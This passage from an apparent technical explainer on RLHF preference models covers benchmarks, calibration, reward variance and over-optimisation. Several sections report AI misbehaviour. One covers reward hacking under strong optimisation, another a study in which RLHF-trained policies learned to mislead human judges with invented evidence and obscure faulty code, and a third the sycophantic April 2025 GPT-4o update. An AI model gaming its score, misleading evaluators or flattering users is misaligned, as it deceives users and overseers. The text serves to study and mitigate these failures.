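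### Preferences during pre-training

Developers can also avoid a separate stage by using scores during pre-training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an existing classifier to score the toxicity of every sentence in the training text. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score, and trained the model to predict the text and markers as usual. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of the samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training to 0.0011. The model kept most of its other abilities, although it did worse at programming when they used the method to enforce a style guide for code.

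This result differs from that of the experiment in which warnings on insecure code did little to stop a model from writing it. The likely reason is that Korbak and colleagues marked good and bad text consistently throughout training and then asked for the good kind every time. Their model still learned to write bad text, but it also learned when to do so.

Models trained with markers throughout pre-training leaked fewer personal details than models given markers only from halfway through. But the method still needs a scorer to label billions of tokens, and a developer who later wants to change the preferences may have to repeat the pre-training. The models had only 124 million parameters, and hostile prompts could still make them produce bad text. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning after ordinary pre-training, but left it out of the comparison because they could not get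 it to work as well as supervised fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore does not show whether markers in pre-training would work better than well-tuned RLHF.

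## How can one tell whether a preference model is good?

The usual test is accuracy. Developers set some comparisons aside before training, then count how often the preference model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would pick that answer about 50% of the time.

### Why accuracy stops short of 100%

Because raters disagree, even a perfect preference model would get some labels wrong. The highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average share of raters in the majority. If raters split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 60 to 40 on the rest, the maximum is 75%, and a model with 73% accuracy is close to the best possible. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so developers usually don't know the maximum.

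*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed language models. The most accurate judge tested, a combination of several large language models, agreed with 68.6% of the votes, and the best preference model agreed with 66.6%. But when the researchers used the combined judge's choices to rank the 20 models that had written the replies, the order was almost the same as the voters' (a rank correlation of 0.97). Many of the judge's disagreements with voters were therefore probably due to noise in individual votes, which averages out over thousands of them. The result doesn't show the highest agreement a judge could reach, which could be well above 69%.

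### Calibration

The difference between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores also predicts how often raters will choose the higher-scoring one. For example, a difference of 0.8 predicts that they will choose it 69% of the time. A preference model is calibrated if raters choose the higher-scoring answer about as often as the model predicts.

Askell and colleagues trained preference models first on Stack Exchange votes and then on comparisons of summaries. On held-out summaries, all but the smallest model were very well calibrated. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result may not hold for summaries from a new policy.

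A preference model can be accurate without being calibrated. Doubling a calibrated model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged, but the model then predicts an 83% chance that raters will prefer an answer they prefer only 69% of the time. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the two answers come in random order, but it can't tell which answer is better.

### What the benchmarks contain

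Benchmarks let developers compare preference models trained on different data. Lambert and others released the first widely used one, RewardBench, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some programming items pair a working program with a faulty one.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A preference model can then do well by recognising the strong model's style. In their own benchmark, the same model usually writes both answers, and the errors are small. One question is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One preference model scored the correct answer 4.48, the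 wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

RM-Bench also tests whether style misleads the preference model. Each of its 1,327 prompts has one correct and one incorrect answer in each of three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The best model of 2024 chose correctly in 89.0% of the easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, but in only 46.6% of the hard pairs, where the incorrect answer does. This is below the 50% expected from guessing.

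Policies trained with DPO scored 2 to 5 points higher on RM-Bench than ordinary preference models trained on the same data. This seems to conflict with the evidence that policies make poor scorers, possibly because mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench score. Policies have also done better than preference models on those subjects elsewhere.

Besides the human votes, Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 answers and a program checked them, so the errors are ones that models make rather than ones that researchers planted. Researchers can also use the 32 answers to test how well a preference model chooses as the number of options grows. On the programming problems, many preference models began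 to choose worse answers when they had more to choose from.

Another weakness of earlier benchmarks, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is that many reuse prompts from the tests that developers later use to evaluate their policies. This overlap can make a benchmark seem better at predicting a policy's performance than it is. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users. Most of its 1,865 items have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing would get about 25% of those items right.

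One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute and scalene. All three wrong answers call it obtuse, and one falsely claims that 80° is greater than 90°. Other items test factual accuracy, safety, staying on topic, and following exact instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

The last group of items covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The preference model should score every correct colour above every wrong one. The gap between the lowest-scoring correct colour and the highest-scoring wrong one should also be larger than the spread of scores among the correct colours. Otherwise, reinforcement learning may teach the policy to say "red" every time.

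| Benchmark | What the preference model compares | Chance | High published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A better and a worse answer | 50% | 97.6% (2026) |
| RM-Bench | Correct and incorrect answers in three styles | 50% | 96.0% (2026) |
| PPE, checked answers | A correct and an incorrect answer from the same model | 50% | 69% (2024) |
| RewardBench 2 | One correct answer and three incorrect ones | 25% | 84.1% (2025) |

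Apart from the PPE figure, these scores are for 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, the preference model trained on 26 million filtered pairs. The RewardBench score comes from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026). It also reports 87.6% on RewardBench 2, but on only 70% of the items, so that figure isn't comparable with Malik and colleagues' 84.1%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the RM-Bench score and 93.5% on the hard pairs. Preference models' accuracy on these pairs has risen from below chance to over 90% in two years.

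Some of the progress may come from tuning models to the tests. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for publicly released preference models than for models they had trained themselves. They take this as a sign that developers had optimised for the first version. On RewardBench 2, the best model chose correctly on only 66.3% of the items with exact instructions.

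### Judging long research reports

Newer benchmarks cover specific uses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers law and lists other benchmarks for instruction following, answers based on retrieved documents, AI agents and images.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) is one of the hardest tests for preference models. It has 331 sets of two to four research reports on the same question, written by AI systems that search the web. Most reports are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The researchers kept only sets whose reports differed in length by no more than 10%, so that preference models couldn't use length to pick the better report. Language models graded the reports against detailed rubrics, and people who had doctorates or were studying for them removed sets where they completely disagreed with the grades.

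Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores 97.6% on the original RewardBench, picked the better of two reports only 68.1% of the time. General language models that read both reports did better, and GPT-4.1 reached 91.9%. This comparison may favour language models, because language models also produced the grades. Still, preference models that did well on the older benchmarks generally did well on this test too. Those benchmarks are therefore a reasonable guide to which preference model is better, but not to how often it will be right.

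When the language models graded each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by 24.8 points on average, largely because they gave many reports the same few grades, most often 80 or 85. The researchers also examined 52 wrong judgements by hand. In 63.5% of them, the judge had relied on qualities that were not in the rubric.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

These benchmarks mainly measure whether a preference model ranks answers correctly. Developers want to know whether the model will produce a better policy, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate preference model can make reinforcement learning extremely slow.

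Reinforcement learning responds to how far each score lies from the average, so if all the answers that a policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)^2,\qquad \bar r=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Each answer counts in proportion to its probability under the policy, so answers that the policy almost never writes hardly matter.

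Suppose a policy writes four summaries, each with probability 0.25, and two preference models score them on a scale from −1 to 1. One model gives the four summaries similar scores and uses the ends of the scale only for answers that this policy doesn't write.

| | True quality | Flat scorer | Spread scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best summary | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| Third | −0.2 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
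| Worst | −0.6 | −0.03 | −0.6 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0005 | 0.2 |

The average score is zero in both cases, so the variance is the average of the squared scores. For the flat scorer this is $(0.0009+0.0001+0.0001+0.0009)/4=0.0005$. For the spread scorer it is $(0.36+0.04+0.04+0.36)/4=0.2$, which is 400 times as large.

The spread scorer ranks one pair wrongly, but at the start of training it improves the summaries 16 times as fast as the flat scorer. This assumes the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer, and no KL penalty. Under these assumptions, true quality at first rises in proportion to the average of quality times score, which is 0.16 for the spread scorer and 0.01 for the flat one.

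Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for true quality as well as for the score. A low variance makes the first updates small, and the proof shows that the updates can't then grow quickly.

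They also prove that a preference model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still train a policy quickly. It only has to give a high score to one good answer that the policy already produces fairly often, and a low score to everything else. This second proof applies only to the simple kind of policy in the example, and both proofs assume very small training steps with exact gradients.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the flat scorer does better there. With two samples, the flat scorer selects summaries with an average quality of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the spread scorer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal for best-of-n.

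One possible fix for the flat scorer is to multiply its scores. GRPO does this in effect when it divides by the standard deviation. That would remove the problem completely in this example, but with a real preference model it also magnifies meaningless differences. Razin and colleagues found that their conclusions also held for GRPO in practice.

### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with six scorers. They used an existing preference model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. Five of the scorers were preference models trained on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. Some comparisons were between the policy's own samples, and the rest were between other models' answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM itself, with the differences between its scores reduced but their order unchanged. The researchers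 put all the scores on a common scale to make their variances comparable.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's samples | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's samples | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy's samples | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy's samples | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy's samples | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
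| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

True quality improved significantly more slowly with the flattened scorer than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's samples and −0.51 on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

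These correlations come from only a few scorers. The researchers deliberately included one that was perfectly accurate but whose scores barely varied, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. They say the relationship depends on which scorers one compares.

Surprisingly, training on a learned preference model's scores improved true quality faster in the first couple of passes than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. ArmoRM was perfectly accurate by definition, but its reward variance was only 0.256. The advantage is limited to early training, because true quality levels off sooner with learned preference models and may fall with longer training.

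The table also shows that a preference model's accuracy depends on whose answers it is tested on. The preference model trained only on other models' answers was right 76.2% of the time on such answers, but only 58.7% on the policy's own samples. A benchmark would give something like the higher figure, although reinforcement learning depends on the lower one. In the experiments, preference models with this pattern were poor at training policies.

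### Good for one policy, poor for another

Because reward variance depends on the policy's probabilities, the same preference model can work well for training one policy and poorly for training another. Suppose it gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the excellent answer will learn quickly, but one that almost never does will get nearly identical scores and learn very little.

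Razin and colleagues tested this with four public preference models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several Pythia and Llama policies. The preference model that led to the highest true quality differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score gave the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most in training. But it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise as much. High variance only makes training fast, and an inaccurate preference model may train the policy in the wrong direction.

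How good a preference model is depends on the policy it is used to train. Before a training run, a developer can sample several of the policy's answers to each training prompt, measure how widely the preference model's scores for them vary, and check its accuracy by having people compare some of the answers. Public rankings can't replace this test because they don't include the developer's policy.

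### Does a higher benchmark rank give a better policy?

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results. For best-of-n, they used 113 preference models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained by imitation, on seven tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a preference model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

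They also trained the same Tulu model using PPO with 17 of the preference models. The benchmark scores could be used to identify the poor preference models, but not the best one. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Preference models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to a similar level, about the 60.3 scored by a comparable policy trained with DPO.

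Some preference models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this. The largest drop came when the preference model and the policy started from different models, for example when the researchers used a scorer built on Meta's Llama Instruct to train the Tulu policy. Results also fell when the preference model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks had the same limitation. Low reward variance or low accuracy on the policy's own samples could explain the poor results, but Malik and colleagues measured neither.

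Frick and colleagues found a closer link between a preference model's accuracy and the quality of the final policy. They had nine preference models label answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on the human votes in PPE best predicted the policies' results, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each preference model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weakness. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' results.

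Differences in how each method uses the scores help reconcile these findings. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the preference model only ranked the 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the ranks to choose pairs for DPO. The size of the score differences had no effect, just as in best-of-n. It does affect PPO, where the benchmark predicted results least well.

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers using PPO take the training recipe of a highly ranked preference model, rather than the model itself, and apply it to a model from the same family as their policy. *PoEM* (2026) predicts the result of a training run by combining policies already trained with other preference models. It used policies trained with five smaller Skywork models to predict the effect of training with the 8-billion-parameter one. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to the actual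 policy than a second training run was. The five smaller models had learned from the same comparisons as the large one. A combination of their scores accounted for 87% of the variation in its scores, while a combination of scores from nine preference models from other groups accounted for only 55%.

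## What happens when a model is trained hard against the score?

Training on a preference model's scores improves a policy's answers only up to a point. After that, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

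### How training finds the scorer's mistakes

A preference model is most accurate on answers like those in its training comparisons. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the preference model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards text that the preference model's training data barely covered. On such text, the score comes to depend mostly on surface features that usually accompany quality.

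Suppose a policy writes good summaries of the rent dispute, like A, 30% of the time, and short summaries that leave out the unpaid rent, like B, 65% of the time. The other 5% are long summaries that also leave out the unpaid rent but describe everything else in detail. The preference model gives the good summaries a score of 1 and the short bad ones 0. It gives the long bad ones 1.5, because longer summaries were usually better in its training data. If we draw one good and one bad summary from this policy, the preference model ranks them correctly 93% of the time.

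In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the score counts for more as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls.

| β | KL divergence | Average score | Good summaries | Long bad summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.38 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 48% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 57% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 44% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 2.76 | 1.48 | 4% | 96% |

The average score rises with each row of the table, but the share of good summaries peaks and then falls sharply. Although the preference model never changes, at $\beta=0.25$ it correctly ranks only 3% of pairs of good and bad summaries from the new policy, because nearly all the bad ones are now long.

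### A gold scorer in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT as a "gold" scorer, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each small model and tracked the gold score.

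Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each experiment, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

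With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain from best-of-n is $d-0.25d^2$. It peaks at $d=2$, where its slope, $1-0.5d$, is zero. The gain there is 1, at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. With 16 samples the gain is already 0.90. With 22,000 samples $d$ is 3 and the gain has fallen to 0.75. At $d=4$, which would take about 24 million samples, the gain would be zero.

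Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They also explain why there is a peak at all. Suppose the score equals true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$ that averages zero, and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

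$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. A higher score still means a better answer, so errors of this kind can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if errors grow as the policy leaves the familiar range, as with the long summaries. Gao and colleagues think these growing errors mostly determine $\beta$, while independent noise lowers $\alpha$.

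Larger preference models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More comparisons helped too, but below about 2,000 the preference models did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

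Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. The two looked more alike when measured against the preference model's own score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate preference model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to policies trained directly on comparisons, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

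The main weakness of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that the gold scorer is right by definition. Real labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a policy can exploit these mistakes too. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out this source of error.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

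$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

In a simplified setting, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$ that suits the prompt. If a fraction $p$ of answers suits any given prompt, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can also gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much its developers know. The smaller limit applies, and a suitable policy can provably come within a constant factor of it.

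Because of the logarithm, the gains grow slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, which supports about twice the KL divergence. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the improvement is about 40% larger, and doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons would add less than 3% more.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the gold scorer and trained smaller preference models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that it had labelled. For each smaller model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest true quality. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this best number of samples. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt M$ 80.3%, and a straight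 line in $M$ 57.1%.

The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish fast. It is weaker evidence for the square root, which beat the plain logarithm by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger models, and only when the labels contained no noise. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so they can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. They selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and they list human preferences and policy training as what to test next.

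### Length, flattery and vague language

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models overrate five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four open preference models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

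The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On vagueness and jargon they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the one with lists 89.5% of the time. But a strong preference isn't always a mistake, since people liked the lists too, and disagreement was lowest there, at about 15%.

Unexpectedly, the language models acting as judges chose flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time and the preference models about as often. Developers who replace human labels with AI labels may therefore add more flattery than they remove.

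Some of these habits probably come from modest patterns in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind the four preference models. When only one answer contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, people mildly disliked the five features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a preference model clearly favoured them (+0.36).

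A list of five suspected biases may miss others. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a preference model's choices, then tested each reason by editing answers and checking whether the score moved as predicted. Using 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter preference model, it identified six suspicious habits. The preference model rewarded padding, polished wording, an assertive tone, repetition of the user's own details, mentions of related uses nobody had asked about, and precise statements of uncertainty. For example, a policy could follow "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a statement that it is 80–90% confident, with nothing to support that figure.

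### Wrong answers that people approve

Long and flattering answers are easy to notice, so it would be worse if training taught a policy to make mistakes that people can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 paid readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using tests of their own if they wished.

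The researchers trained the policies with PPO against three scores. The first came from a preference model trained on judgements of such arguments, and the second from one trained on general chat votes. The third rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students also wrote mostly simple tests. People's approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

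| Task and training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised preference model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the policy's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. One faulty program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the student's first test.

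In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much this proves. They report that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy, and that in about 86% to 88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The preference models did not receive the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

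Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general preference model, but supplied the full story, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly changed, though it no longer fell as the score rose. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real labellers can't check everything either.

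I find the criticism largely persuasive for the reading task. When a policy has no way to find the right answer, training can only make it more persuasive. The experiment shows what happens when neither the policy nor the scorer can check the facts. This does occur in practice, but the experiment probably exaggerates how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming result has fewer known faults. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed score caused the problem.

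### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

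OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy too. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says other changes, such as better use of memory, may have contributed. It published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings mattered.

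The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so it shared their bias. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evaluation and trial results and released the update. The company has since promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

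### Stopping early and collecting fresh comparisons

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it helped no more than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the preference model's score without measurably improving true quality. Its only effect on true quality was to make it level off sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

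A developer who stops training early also has to decide when, and can't tell from the score. A second preference model trained on other comparisons, like the one Bai and colleagues used, can give a warning. The law that Aouad and colleagues propose suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but developers can't use it to calculate the limit for a particular task because nobody knows $p$.

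Fresh comparisons attack the cause, since they make the preference model accurate again where the policy now is. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers cover a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new preference model on fresh comparisons before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

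With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, a single run of reinforcement learning peaks at $d=4.48$, with a gain of 1.79. Covering the same distance in two stages gives a gain of 3.04. The extra term does not correct for ordinary noise, which lowers $\alpha$, and the formula must break down for very short stages. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, but Bai and colleagues found that comparisons of better replies produce better policies, which is consistent with it.

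### Averaging several scorers

An ensemble is a group of preference models trained separately. Developers can use the models' average score, or the lowest, so that a high score from one model is not enough. This works when the models make different mistakes. If only one of three models overrates long summaries, using the lowest score keeps that mistake from inflating the result.

Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles of preference models reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and others in 2023, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. This is unsurprising, since models trained on similar data may share the same weaknesses.

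### Training against shortcuts

Developers can also try to remove the biases from the preference model itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that labelled the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often people and the models chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

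He and colleagues made similar pairs for the habits they had discovered, by adding a habit to the worse answer and keeping the better one unchanged. As a control, they also trained each preference model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks.

| Preference model | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
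|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The targeted pairs helped most each time, but any extra data would have produced more than half of the improvement. The Skywork model, which was the best to begin with, gained only about one point.

A third approach reweights the existing pairs without adding new ones. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the better answer in each pair to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, and measures how much the preference model's output changes. If it changes a lot, the model is probably relying on style, so that pair gets less weight in training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one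 twice the size. The method has to recompute the weights during training, because fixing them in advance lowered accuracy to 38.5%. Despite the gains, both models remain far behind the best ones on this test.

All these figures describe preference models. A policy trained hard on a corrected score may still learn to exploit another weakness in it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives some reason to worry, because adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

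### Training that tolerates wrong rewards

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that careless scoring often doesn't ruin a policy. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using GRPO with no effective KL penalty. The reward came from a language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They tried graders of very different price and quality, and had three leading language models grade the resulting policies.

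Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, as the grader scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader in each test. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and the grading cost 98.8% less than with the leading models. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a grader in advance might do worse.

A grader's agreement with the leading models was a poor guide to which grader to train with. On one set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok 4.20. Grader quality still mattered at the low end, where training with the weakest grader left the smallest policy scoring well below where it had started.

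### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

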